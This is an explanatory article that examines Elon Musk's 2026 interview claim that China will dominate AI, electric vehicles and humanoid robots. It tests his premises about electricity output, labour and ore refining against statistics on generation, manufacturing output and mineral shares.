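# Musk's warning that China will dominate AI, electric vehicles and humanoid robots

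## What Musk said and how the argument runs

Elon Musk is the chief executive of Tesla, which makes electric cars, and of SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops artificial intelligence (AI). In an interview published on 5 February 2026, he said that China would "utterly dominate" unless the United States produced breakthrough innovations. He was answering a question about AI, electric vehicles and humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and meant to do jobs that people do now. Musk cited China's electricity supply, ore refineries and workforce as reasons. He saw robots that build more robots as the main way for the United States to avoid this outcome.

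The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder and president of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Musk together. Patel released the conversation on his show, the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Collison released it on his, Cheeky Pint. Patel's version runs to 2 hours 49 minutes, of which about fourteen minutes are on China. Its title, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026), comes from a forecast about data centres in orbit.

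Besides making cars, Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, on 2 February, three days before the interview appeared, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. xAI already owned the social network X. SpaceX listed its shares that summer, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 85.1%. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that talks on a merger between Tesla and SpaceX were progressing but had produced no agreement, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

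### The exchange

The China discussion began when Collison asked what policies Musk would change if he set all the rules. Musk said he would remove whatever limits the supply of electricity, including US tariffs on solar panels, but doubted the government could do much else. Collison then asked whether more export controls (government limits on selling certain goods abroad) might help keep an American lead. Musk answered by describing how advanced Chinese manufacturing already is. His doubt about government matters for the rest of the argument because it leaves technology as almost the only thing that could change the outcome.

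After a long discussion of refining, labour and robots, Patel asked what would happen to world markets as Chinese electric-car production grew. Musk predicted a "massive flood" of Chinese vehicles and of most other manufactured things. Patel then summarised what he took Musk to be saying. "Absent some sort of humanoid recursive miracle in the next few years", he said, China would "just dominate" the whole chain of manufacturing, energy and raw materials, whether for AI, electric vehicles or humanoids. Musk replied, "In the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate."

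So Patel supplied both the list of industries and the verb. Musk neither repeated the list nor objected to it, and it is fair to say he accepted it. But he widened Patel's exception from a humanoid miracle to breakthrough innovations of any kind, and he left out Patel's time frame of the next few years.

Collison suggested that robotics was the main breakthrough. Musk did not quite agree, saying that scaling up AI in space would take humanoid robots, AI that can handle the physical world and the launch of a million tons of cargo into orbit each year. He then added his favourite project, a mass driver on the Moon that would launch cargo into space without rockets, and said, "I call that winning."

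Both hosts published transcripts, and the decisive sentence is identical in the two. Elsewhere they differ slightly, mostly by a word or two, and only the difference in chapter headings could mislead a reader. The chapter is titled "Does China win by default?" in the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript and "Why China wins by default" in Cheeky Pint's. Musk used neither phrase in the exchange.

A different wording was circulating within days. Deep News' *Elon Musk Predicts China's Total Dominance in AI and Manufacturing Sectors*, dated 9 February, quotes Musk as saying that China will "completely dominate" fields such as AI, electric vehicles and humanoid robotics. This replaces "utterly" with "completely" and attributes Patel's list to Musk. The article also changes Musk's remark that the United States "might have a shot at the robot front" to "in robotics, we might have a chance". Its version of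 the electricity claim differs in substance. Musk said Chinese output would exceed three times the American figure, but Deep News had it exceeding the American figure *by* more than three times, which would make it more than four times as large. Deep News named no source for its wording, and how the changes came about is not documented.

### The five premises

Musk never set his case out in order. The pieces are scattered over the fourteen minutes, and they come to five premises.

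1. China's electricity output will pass three times that of the United States in 2026, and electricity output tracks industrial capacity, that is, how much a country's factories can produce. Musk's reason was that factories cannot run without power. He concluded that China's industrial capacity would be about three times America's, "as rough approximation".
2. China refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined. Refining turns mined ore into metal or chemicals pure enough for industry. Twice everyone else's total is two thirds of the world's, and Musk called the figure a rough guess. For gallium, a metal he mentioned for its use in solar cells, he thought the Chinese share was 98%.
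3. China has four times as many people as the United States and they work harder, so the United States cannot win with human labour. If productivity per person is equal, Musk said, Americans will do a quarter of what the Chinese do, and he suspected that Chinese productivity might be the higher of the two. He also pointed to an American birth rate below replacement since about 1971.
4. Strength in these foundations carries through to finished goods. Energy is the bottom layer in Musk's picture, with mining and refining above it. Any product will therefore have some Chinese content, and in cars Chinese companies will go "all the way to the finished product".
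5. Only breakthroughs could offset all this, chiefly a robot-building loop, in which robots help to make more robots and production feeds its own growth. A country making hundreds of millions of robots a year would, Musk said, be the most competitive "by far".

The first and third premises both estimate China's capacity relative to America's. The estimate is four times based on population, or more if the Chinese do work harder, and three times based on electricity. Those figures are close enough for a podcast remark, but the difference between them shows that they are only rough.

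The argument depends on the fourth premise more than its place in the conversation suggests, because electricity, refined metal and workers are inputs, while the forecast is about cars, robots and AI. Musk's main example was rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors. American mines ship the ore to China, where companies refine it, make it into magnets, build the magnets into motor parts and sell those back to America. This is good evidence that Chinese refiners are in the middle of the supply chain, but weaker evidence about who ends up with the finished product, because in his example the motor parts return to an American buyer.

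For AI, the argument also needs a premise that is not among the five, that China will be able to make advanced chips. AI data centres need these chips as well as power, and Musk agreed that China could not yet make the best ones. Earlier in the interview, he said the obstacle was that Chinese chipmakers could not buy machines from ASML, a Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest circuits. He expected China to be making "pretty compelling chips in three or four years". If he is wrong about that, premises 1 to 4 could all be true and China could still trail in compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models.

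Patel pointed out a problem with premise 5 during the interview. If skilled factory labour decides who can build the most humanoids, he said, then China, which has more of it and already makes more humanoids, will get self-multiplying robots first. Musk replied, "Well, we'll see. Maybe." Patel also argued that building a million robots requires the manufacturing strength that the robots are supposed to supply. Musk thought a small number of robots would be enough to start the loop, and that it would close "pretty quickly". If he is right, that answers the second point. He did not answer the first, which is more serious because a loop that started sooner in China would add to the Chinese lead.

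Musk had made most of these claims before February. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2023 he predicted the ten leading carmakers of the future would be Tesla and nine Chinese companies. In January 2024 he said that without trade barriers Chinese electric-car makers would "pretty much demolish" most of their rivals. By April 2025 he was making a similar prediction about robots, with Tesla first and Chinese companies in the places below it. He was using the electricity figure by January 2026. investingLive reported that he cited it on another podcast, Moonshots, and summarised his claim as China being set to "dominate" AI compute. According to climateerinvest's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026), a blog post reproducing a Business Insider story, Musk's own words there were that China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute".

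He has kept to this view since. In July 2026 he told The Economist (*Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*) that there was a "good chance" Chinese AI firms would be "the leaders at some point", and that China was closer than most people realise to making its own chip-printing machines. At the December shareholder meeting he said that all the companies he knew of that could compete with Tesla in mass-producing humanoids were Chinese, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克谈机器人竞争最大对手* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The February interview stands out because it contains his whole chain of reasoning.

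### What "dominate" could mean

Musk did not say what he meant by dominating, and the word covers at least four different situations.

The plainest kind of dominance is having the largest share of output. Axios' *Newsom calls Musk "one of the great disappointments" of this era* (2026) put China's share of the global electric-vehicle market at 70%, which most people would call dominance. Dominance can also mean a technical lead. When Patel brought up the Chinese company Unitree, whose humanoids he priced at $6,000 to $13,000, Musk answered that they lacked the intelligence and dexterity he was designing into Optimus. If he is right, Unitree could sell far more robots than Tesla even though its robots were less capable.

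A country can also dominate by controlling an input that others cannot replace. The standard example is ASML, a single company in a small country. It has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, so a government that can stop it selling to China can hold back a whole industry there. Finally, a country can dominate by earning the largest share of profits. If a country's factories built most of the world's cars at almost no margin, while a foreign brand with a tenth of the sales earned more than all of them together, that country would dominate by output but not by profit.

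Premises 1 and 3 are about quantity, so they bear mainly on output. Premise 2 could support a claim about control of inputs if other countries could not build their own refineries in reasonable time. Nothing in the five premises bears directly on profits, and very little bears on technical leads. The argument therefore falls well short of showing that China will "utterly dominate" in all four senses.

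The forecast is even harder to test because it is conditional. "Unless the US has a breakthrough, China will dominate" is false only if there is no breakthrough and China still doesn't dominate. Musk gave no date and didn't say what would count as a breakthrough. If American companies are still making the best AI models in 2031, a critic would count that against him, but a defender could reply that those models were the breakthrough. Patel's version is easier to check because he gives a rough deadline and specifies the kind of miracle required.

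In the same interview, Musk said the United States was certain to go bankrupt under its national debt unless AI and robotics rescued the economy. His first warning made the same exception for AI and robots. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'* (Ma, 2026) reported the bankruptcy remark two days later.

The argument can still be tested. Premises 1 to 3 are mostly about the present and can be checked against figures for electricity, refining, population and hours worked. Premise 4 can be tested one industry at a time.

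### Musk's interests and his record

Musk sells, or hopes to sell, the things that he says could save the United States. He told shareholders in December that Optimus might in the long run bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), another Chinese report of the meeting. SpaceX, which would carry the data centres to orbit, filed for its stock-market listing less than two months after the interview. A listener who believes that China wins by default, and that only humanoid robots and computing in space can prevent it, has a reason to buy shares in both companies. In his older predictions, Tesla was also the one exception Musk made to Chinese leadership, both among carmakers and among robot makers.

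His interests conflict, though, and his positions are hard to explain by a single motive. Tesla's Shanghai factory has built more than 4.5 million cars, over 45% of the company's worldwide total, according to 财闻's *一图看热点丨马斯克谈中国与AI未来* (2026), a summary of an interview Musk gave to Chinese state television in September. Tesla also wants Chinese regulators to approve its driver-assistance software. Praising Chinese industry does him no harm in Beijing and may help. But ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026) pointed out that the 100% US tariff on Chinese electric cars protects Tesla more than anyone, and alarm about China helps to keep such tariffs in place. Musk has also opposed a proposed ban on American companies using Chinese AI models, which would presumably have helped his own AI business.

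Whether Musk's statements are reliable is a separate question from his motive. The harshest assessment comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He calls Musk an "unreliable narrator" who often says things that anyone could find to be false with ordinary effort. As one example, he cites Musk's claim, written in the days after the interview, that Tesla has no safety team, when it has an Environmental, Health and Safety team. Mowshowitz is blunter about schedules, writing, "If Elon Musk gives you a timeline on something, it means nothing." He answered the prediction that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months with only "No" and the 19% chance then showing on the forecasting site Manifold.

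Events since have given him some support. In January 2026 Musk expected China and Europe to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software in February. *特斯拉股东大会*, by the Chinese reporter 刘 (2026), says that in December he was hoping for Chinese approval that month. Musk candidly told Patel and Collison that he sets deadlines he expects to miss about half the time, so his dates are not ordinary forecasts.

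On China, Mowshowitz thinks Musk has "terminal hardware manufacturing brain", meaning that he judges an economy almost entirely by its factories. Mowshowitz objects that flat American electricity output is a policy choice, that Chinese birth rates are very low too, and that plenty of people would move to America to take the jobs Musk says it lacks the workers to fill. These are objections to premises 1 and 3, and they can be judged on evidence unrelated to Musk's character.

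Mowshowitz also concedes that Musk gets "many very important things right" and has built great companies with the same habits that make him a poor source for details. The Economist took a similar view in July, saying that Musk's optimism about AI conveniently serves his own interests but that his predictions are still worth taking seriously. Both are right to separate Musk's reliability and motives from whether he is correct. A prediction that serves his interests can still be true, so the sensible response is to check it against the evidence.

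Most of the argument can be checked without relying on Musk's word, including the claim that China generates three times as much electricity as the United States and the claims about refining and population. But premise 5, that the robot-building loop will close "pretty quickly" and from a small number of robots, is a prediction about the schedule of Musk's own product. In the interview he gave no evidence for it beyond his confidence.

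## Electricity output as a measure of industrial capacity

Premise 1 combines Musk's forecast that China would generate three times as much electricity as the United States in 2026 with an inference from electricity output to industrial capacity. The forecast is too high, since China generates about 2.4 times as much and, at this year's growth rates, will take at least another twelve years to reach three times. The inference has more serious problems, although its result is, partly by luck, close to one serious estimate of how much more Chinese factories produce than American ones.

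### Is the ratio three?

Statisticians measure both electricity generation, which is what power plants produce, and consumption, which is what users take. Musk said "output", so generation is the fairer test of his claim. National totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to one billion kilowatt-hours.

China generated 10,575 TWh of electricity in 2025, 4.8% more than in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts US generation at 4,425 TWh in 2025 and forecasts 4,539 TWh for 2026. China therefore generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. To generate more than three times the US forecast for 2026, China would have to increase its output by 29%, to more than 13,600 TWh.

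Consumption gives a slightly higher ratio. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports that China used 10,368 TWh in 2025. The United States used 4,195 TWh, according to EIA data published by Mining Weekly (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese use rose 3.7% to 8,944 TWh, according to the National Energy Administration (国家能源局, *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%*, 2026). If that pace holds, China will use about 10,750 TWh this year. In July, the EIA forecast that the United States would use 4,269 TWh. By October it expected growth of 2.2%, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), which would bring US use to about 4,290 TWh. China's projected use is about 2.5 times either US figure.

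Both ratios slightly overstate China's lead. Chinese generation figures include the electricity that power plants use to run themselves, which American figures leave out. Chinese consumption figures include that electricity and the electricity lost on the way to customers, while American consumption figures include neither.

China's monthly figures can lead to the opposite mistake, a ratio that is too low, because they cover only industrial companies above a set size, according to a note in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in December 2025*. Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* puts China's 2025 output on that narrower count at 9,716 TWh, only 2.2 times the American total. Output on this count grew just 1.8% in the first ten months of 2026 and fell 2.1% in October, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *国家统计局：10月份规上工业发电量7940亿千瓦时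 同比下降2.1%* (2026). Total consumption rose in October. The narrower count misses small producers such as households and shops with rooftop solar panels, which become more numerous every year.

How long China needs to reach three depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If the ratio now is r, and Chinese use grows at a rate c and American use at a rate u, the number of years is

ln(3 / r) ÷ ln((1 + c) / (1 + u)).

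If the ratio starts at 2.5 and annual growth is 3.7% in China and 2.2% in the United States, it would take about 12 years. It would take about six if China returns to its 2025 growth rate of 5% and the United States grows at 2%. Starting from the generation ratio instead adds two or three years to the first estimate and one year to the second.

There is some reason to expect electricity use to grow faster than 3.7%. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, forecast growth of 5% to 6% for 2026, according to *China Telecommunication Union*, a machine translation of its report published by Webull. Mild weather explains part of the shortfall. Household use fell 6.4% in October because October 2025 had been exceptionally hot in eastern and central China. Total use has grown by about 6% a year since October 2024. But use in energy-hungry industries also fell for three months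 in a row, according to Xinhua's *今年前10个月全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (王, 2026), and the weather does not explain that decline.

Musk is right about the direction but wrong about the date, probably by six to fifteen years. Better figures were easy to find. Less than three weeks before the interview appeared, Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reported that, according to the Chinese government, China used more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

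Musk's threefold figure may come from generating capacity, which is the most that a country's power plants could produce at one moment. China had 3,891 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of capacity at the end of 2025, about three times the roughly 1,300 GW in the United States. But Musk said "output" each time, and his argument depends on output, because factories run on the electricity that plants actually generate, and solar panels generate none at night.

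### Growth outside China

Earlier in the interview, Musk said that electrical output everywhere outside China was "more or less flat", with maybe a slight increase. American generation did barely change for more than a decade after 2007, while China's more than doubled, but American generation is now growing again. According to the EIA, it grew 2.7% in 2025 and is forecast to grow 2.6% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027.

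World electricity generation rose by about 940 TWh, or 3%, in 2025, according to Energy Institute data summarised on the climate website Carbon Brief in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). China accounted for about 485 TWh of the increase, just over half. Generation in the rest of the world grew by roughly 2%, or about 455 TWh, which is about one and a half times what the United Kingdom uses in a year. The energy think tank Ember measured demand instead of generation and found a slightly smaller world increase of 849 TWh (*Global Electricity Review 2026*, 2026).

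India fits Musk's description worst. Its electricity generation grew by about 5% a year in the decade to 2024. Demand rose more slowly than usual in 2025, but Ember notes that India installed more solar capacity than the United States for the first time that year.

The gap in electricity demand growth between China and the rest of the world may also be narrowing. The International Energy Agency expects world demand to rise 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA* (2026). Chinese use has grown 3.7% so far this year, so if the agency's forecast is right, use in the rest of the world is growing nearly as fast. This comparison is very uncertain because the forecast dates from July and may assume faster Chinese growth than has occurred.

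Musk was comparing electricity with AI chips, whose output he said was growing exponentially, and 2% growth does look flat next to that. But "flat" is several years out of date as a description of how other countries compare with China.

### New power plants, solar tariffs and permits

China's lead over the United States is much larger in new capacity than in output. China's capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025, including about 314 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind. American developers added 53 GW, the most since 2002, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Of that, 15 GW was batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. The Chinese total excludes batteries, so the comparable American figure is 38 GW, and China added about fourteen times as much. The EIA counts only large installations. Including American rooftop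 panels would lower the multiple, but not below ten.

China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity by the end of October 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026), which means it added about 270 GW in ten months. Solar made up about 130 GW of that, down sharply from 2025. American developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, made up of 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 12 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas. They will probably fall short, since the EIA's November outlook forecasts that American solar capacity will rise by only 31 GW this year.

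These figures overstate how fast China's electricity supply is growing, because solar panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather. Chinese capacity grew 16.1% in 2025, but generation grew only 4.8%. Chinese plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, a third of the time available and 214 hours fewer than a year earlier. Solar panels produced about 13% of their theoretical maximum in 2025. The 314 GW of solar capacity that China added that year should therefore generate about 350 TWh annually, which is still about 8% of US generation.

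Musk attributes the American shortfall to tariffs and permits. He called the tariffs on imported solar equipment "gigantic", put them at several hundred percent, and described American production as "pitiful". His figure is fair for some of the tariffs, but the rates depend on the manufacturer and the country. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department set duties on solar cells and panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, where Chinese companies had moved production after earlier tariffs on China itself. Some manufacturers got rates below 50%, while Cambodian companies that had stopped cooperating with the investigation got more than 3,500%.

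Musk's position on the solar tariffs is not quite consistent. In the same conversation he said that a country needs tariffs to protect its industry when another country subsidises its exports. Such subsidies were one of the Commerce Department's two grounds for the solar duties, and the other was that companies were selling below a fair price. He also seems to have had the price of solar cells wrong. He said they cost 25 to 30 cents a watt in China, but complete Chinese panels were selling for about 10 cents a watt in 2025. His figure is closer to what American buyers paid, which helps his case against the tariffs.

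Tariffs make American solar power more expensive, but developers still built 27 GW of large solar plants in 2025. Permits and grid connections may be bigger obstacles. Musk said a utility takes a year just to study a request to connect a large user, and that xAI had to put a data centre's gas turbines in Mississippi after permit trouble in Tennessee. Power plants wait longer. *Queued Up*, a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that about 2,600 GW of generation and storage projects were waiting for a grid connection at the end of 2023, twice the combined capacity of all existing American power plants. A typical project completed in 2023 had taken about five years from its connection request. Many of the waiting projects are speculative and will never be built, but they slow down the serious ones.

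Musk credited the Trump administration with removing federal obstacles and said that much of the permitting is up to the states. The EIA's figures fit that. Texas, which connects new plants faster than most of the country, has 40% of the large solar capacity and 53% of the batteries planned for 2026. It also has sun and cheap land, but so do Arizona and Nevada. This supports Mowshowitz's objection that flat output is a policy choice. He also blames economics, which deserves more weight than Musk gave it. When demand does not rise for fifteen years, a utility that builds power plants loses money on them, even if permits are easy to get.

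Musk's remedy is to make solar cells in America. He said in the interview that SpaceX and Tesla were both building towards 100 GW a year, starting from raw materials. At Davos in January, he had said the two teams were working separately (pv magazine USA, 2026), which suggests 100 GW each. Chinese factories made 833 GW of solar cells in 2025, so one 100 GW programme would equal about an eighth of that.

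Even one such programme would change the electricity ratio a lot, though. Patel assumed in the interview that panels on American ground average a quarter of their maximum output over a year. On that assumption, 100 GW of new panels would generate about 219 TWh a year, nearly 5% of current American output. Two programmes running at full rate would raise annual output by about 440 TWh each year, more than the current yearly growth in Chinese use. If Musk delivered both programmes and put the panels on the ground, premise 1 would never come true.

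However, Musk intends to send many of the solar cells into orbit, and the programme is starting from very little. It also depends on China. Fortune cited reports that Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of solar manufacturing equipment from Chinese suppliers, including Suzhou Maxwell Technologies.

### Why people use electricity as a proxy

Even if the ratio were exactly three, concluding anything about factories from it would require a further step, which Musk defended in a single sentence.

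Electricity output has practical advantages as a measure of industrial capacity. Meters record electricity in physical units, so nobody has to convert currencies or correct for inflation. Storing it is expensive, so countries use almost all of it as they make it. The figures come out within weeks, and local officials who want to look successful will find them harder to falsify than growth figures. Xinhua's report calls electricity use "a key barometer of economic activity".

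The best-known advocate of the method was Li Keqiang, China's premier from 2013 to 2023. In 2007, when he was Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province, he told the American ambassador that China's figures for gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) were "man-made". He preferred figures for electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending. WikiLeaks published the ambassador's account in 2010, and The Economist combined the three series into an index it called the Li Keqiang index.

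Economists had been making similar checks for years, with mixed results. Thomas Rawski (2001), in *What Is Happening to China's GDP Statistics?*, pointed out that official GDP had grown by nearly a quarter between 1997 and 2000 while energy use fell by about an eighth, and concluded that officials had greatly exaggerated growth. Chinese statisticians later revised energy use in those years upwards because they had missed coal from small mines that were supposed to have closed, so part of the discrepancy came from faulty energy data. In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2017) tested Li's three series against satellite measurements of the brightness of Chinese cities at night to decide how much weight each series deserved. They concluded that official figures may have understated growth.

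All this research follows one country over time. Musk compares two countries at one moment, which is a different and harder use of the same data. Call a country's electricity use E, its industrial output Y and the electricity it needs per unit of output e, so that E = e × Y. Then

China's Y ÷ America's Y = (China's E ÷ America's E) ÷ (China's e ÷ America's e).

The amount of electricity a country uses per unit of industrial output usually changes slowly, so growth in its electricity output is a decent guide to growth in its industrial output over a year or two. But this ratio can be several times higher in one country than in another, and Musk's inference works only if it is the same in China and America.

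### Where the proxy fails

Much electricity is not used in factories, and the share that is differs greatly between China and the United States. In China in 2025, mining, manufacturing, utilities and construction used 64% of the total, services 19% and households 15%. The EIA's July forecast for American sales in 2026 was 1,508 TWh to households, 1,550 TWh to commercial customers such as shops and offices, and 1,065 TWh, about a quarter of the total, to industry.

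The overall ratio of 2.5 therefore averages very different ratios for households, services and industry. Scaling ten months of data up to a full year, Chinese households are using about 1,610 TWh this year, barely more than American households, although China has four times as many people. For services the ratio is about 1.4. For industry it is about 6.4, as Chinese industry used 5,637 TWh in ten months, or about 6,760 TWh a year. If electricity measured industrial capacity, Musk should have said that China's was about six times America's.

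The ratio of 6.4 is inexact because the two countries define industry differently. The Chinese figure includes the power industry's own use and losses in the wires, together perhaps 8% of the country's electricity. The American figure covers only what utilities sell, so it leaves out the electricity factories generate for themselves, which accounts for most of the roughly 140 TWh gap between total American electricity use and sales. But it includes farms and building sites, which China counts separately. Adjusting for the power industry and factories' own generation lowers the ratio to about five. Scaling up ten months of data adds a smaller error.

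A ratio of five is still far higher than any estimate of the ratio of Chinese to American factory output, mainly because of metals and chemicals. Aluminium is the extreme case, because smelters use an electric current to separate the metal from its ore, which takes about 13,500 kilowatt-hours per tonne. China made 45 million tonnes in 2025, using around 600 TWh, more than half of all the electricity that American utilities sell to industry. The United States smelts less than a million tonnes and imports most of what it needs, largely from Canada. When an American factory makes aircraft parts from Canadian aluminium, the electricity used to smelt the metal doesn't appear in American figures.

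Products made later in the supply chain need far less electricity per unit of value. China's high-tech and equipment manufacturers used 1,073 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, 19% of industrial electricity. Yet equipment makers alone, which make cars, machinery and electronics, produced 36.8% of the value added by China's larger industrial companies in 2025. Musk was asked about these industries, and electricity is a poor measure of their capacity even within China.

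Electricity output may also understate how fast high-tech and equipment makers are growing. Their electricity use rose 8.5% in the first ten months of 2026, twice as fast as in industry as a whole. Crude steel output fell 4.4% in 2025 and cement output fell 6.9%. If an economy makes less steel and cement and more robots, its electricity use will grow more slowly, and someone relying on Musk's proxy would mistake that for weakness.

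Other growth in electricity use has little to do with producing more. Chinese vehicle charging and battery swapping used 150 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 56%, and internet data services used 89 TWh, up 41%. Their combined growth accounts for about a quarter of the increase in Chinese electricity use. Switching a car from petrol or a boiler from coal to electricity raises demand without adding industrial capacity. Evans and Nam report that electricity already supplies 30% of the energy that Chinese users consume, compared with about 22% worldwide. American factories get much of their heat from cheap natural gas, so counting only electricity misses some American production.

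Efficiency gains also make capacity look smaller than it is. If a factory replaces its motors with ones that use 20% less power and produces the same amount, its capacity has not changed, but by Musk's measure it has shrunk by a fifth.

### Measuring the factories directly

Manufacturing value added and gross output are better measures for comparing industries than electricity use, although they give different results. Value added is the value of what factories produce minus the value of the inputs they buy. Gross output is the full value of production, without subtracting those inputs. If a carmaker buys $22,000 of parts and sells the finished car for $30,000, its value added is $8,000 and its gross output is $30,000. The $22,000 also counts towards the parts makers' gross output, and the steel in the parts counts again towards the steelworks' gross output.

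In *China is the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower* (2024), the economist Richard Baldwin used OECD data to compare countries by gross manufacturing output. He found that China accounted for 35% of the world total in 2020, more than the next nine countries combined, and the United States for 12%.

The table lists these measures beside the electricity ratios. The value-added figures come from the World Bank and US government accounts. China's GDP at market prices is the official total in yuan, converted at the average exchange rate for 2025. The purchasing-power GDP figures are International Monetary Fund estimates, which adjust for the lower prices of goods and services in China.

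| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial electricity use, 2026 | about 6,760 TWh | about 1,065 TWh | 6.4 (about 5 after rough adjustment) |
| Gross manufacturing output, 2020 | 35% of world | 12% of world | 2.9 |
| Total electricity use, 2026 | about 10,750 TWh | about 4,290 TWh | 2.5 |
| Electricity generation, 2025 | 10,575 TWh | 4,425 TWh | 2.4 |
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | about $4.7 trillion | about $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
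| GDP at purchasing-power prices, 2025 | about $41 trillion | about $31 trillion | 1.3 |
| GDP at market prices, 2025 | $19.6 trillion | about $31 trillion | 0.6 |

Musk's ratio of three is almost exactly the gross-output ratio, but this is mostly coincidence. Total electricity includes homes and offices, which lowers his ratio, and Chinese industry uses three or four times as much electricity per dollar of value added, which raises it. These two errors nearly cancel, but they would not for most other pairs of countries. Iceland, with its aluminium smelters, generates far more electricity per person than Germany but is not the greater industrial power.

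Gross output far exceeds value added in China because Chinese factories buy many parts and materials, mostly from other Chinese factories, and each sale adds to the total. This is double counting if the aim is to measure the income manufacturing creates, so value added is the right measure for that purpose. Gross output is more useful for judging whether a country could make a car or a robot from ore upwards without foreign help, because it reflects the long domestic supply chain.

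A forecast of a "massive flood" of Chinese goods is about the number of goods, but the value-added ratio of 1.6 measures their value at market exchange rates, and Chinese goods are cheap. If a Chinese factory sells the same machine for a third less than an American one, a ratio of 1.6 in dollars would mean 2.4 in machines. The price gap varies by product, and nobody knows the average well. It has probably been widening, since Chinese producer prices fell 2.6% in 2025 while American prices rose.

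Industrial capacity also includes idle plants, but counting them changes the comparison between China and the United States little. China's larger industrial companies used 74.4% of their capacity in 2025, and the Federal Reserve estimates that American industry also uses about three quarters of its capacity.

GDP is the wrong measure for this premise, although Musk invited the comparison by calling electricity a good proxy for "the real economy". At market prices the American economy is still about 50% larger than China's, because Americans produce far more services and charge more for them. Market-price GDP is useful for comparing countries' ability to pay for imports, foreign investments or a trillion dollars of data centres, while purchasing-power GDP is better for comparing what they can afford at home, where they pay domestic wages and prices.

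A fair replacement for premise 1 would be that Chinese factories produce between 1.6 and three times as much as American ones, depending on whether one counts income or goods. That makes China by far the largest manufacturer, and it supports a forecast that China will dominate in the sense of having the largest share of output. It gives much less support to a forecast that China will dominate in profits. In 2025 the value added by Chinese industry grew 5.8% after inflation, while the profits of the larger industrial companies grew 0.6%.

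## Refining of ores and rare earths

Premise 2, that China does two thirds of the world's refining, fits the figures better than premise 1. China's share averages close to 70% across the minerals that governments worry about most. But the share varies by mineral, and China refines less than a third of the world's nickel and nearly all of its gallium. A large share also gives China power over buyers only if they cannot find another supplier in time.

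### Shares by mineral

Musk said "on average", and his claim has good support when read that way. The International Energy Agency found that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals in 2024, with an average share of around 70%.

The table below gives China's share of eight materials in 2025. The aluminium, copper and gallium figures come from US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheets: Merrill's *Aluminum* (2026), Flanagan's *Copper* (2026) and Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026). The others are IEA figures from BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a weekly review by the Bank of Finland.

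| Material | China's share of refined output | China ÷ rest of world |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% | 99 |
| Battery-grade graphite | 94% | 16 |
| Rare earths for magnets | 84% | 5.3 |
| Cobalt | 76% | 3.2 |
| Lithium | 74% | 2.8 |
| Aluminium | 61% | 1.6 |
| Copper | 48% | 0.9 |
| Nickel | 31% | 0.4 |

The simple average of China's eight shares is 71%, or 2.4 times the rest of the world's share. That average gives gallium the same weight as copper, although the world produced 900 tonnes of gallium in 2025 and 29 million tonnes of refined copper. China's share of total tonnes depends almost entirely on aluminium and copper. It produced 59 million of the world's 103 million tonnes of those two metals, which is 57%, or 1.3 times as much as all other countries combined. Including steel, of which China makes about half, would lower the figure further.

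Weighting by value also gives copper far more influence than gallium, because at 2025 prices the world's refined copper was worth roughly $280 billion and its gallium about $0.5 billion. Even a share of value would overstate what Chinese refiners contribute, because much of the price of refined copper comes from the ore, and China mines only 8% of the world's copper.

China's average share also depends on which minerals are counted. Agencies list a mineral as "strategic" partly because one country dominates its supply, so an average over such a list will be high. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) covers 77 commodities, and China was the largest producer of 39 of them in 2023. Counting refineries by location rather than ownership, however, can understate China's share. Indonesia refines more nickel than China, but BOFIT notes that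 Chinese-owned firms control about 75% of Indonesia's refining capacity. Counting those plants as Chinese would raise China's share of nickel refining from 31% to more than half.

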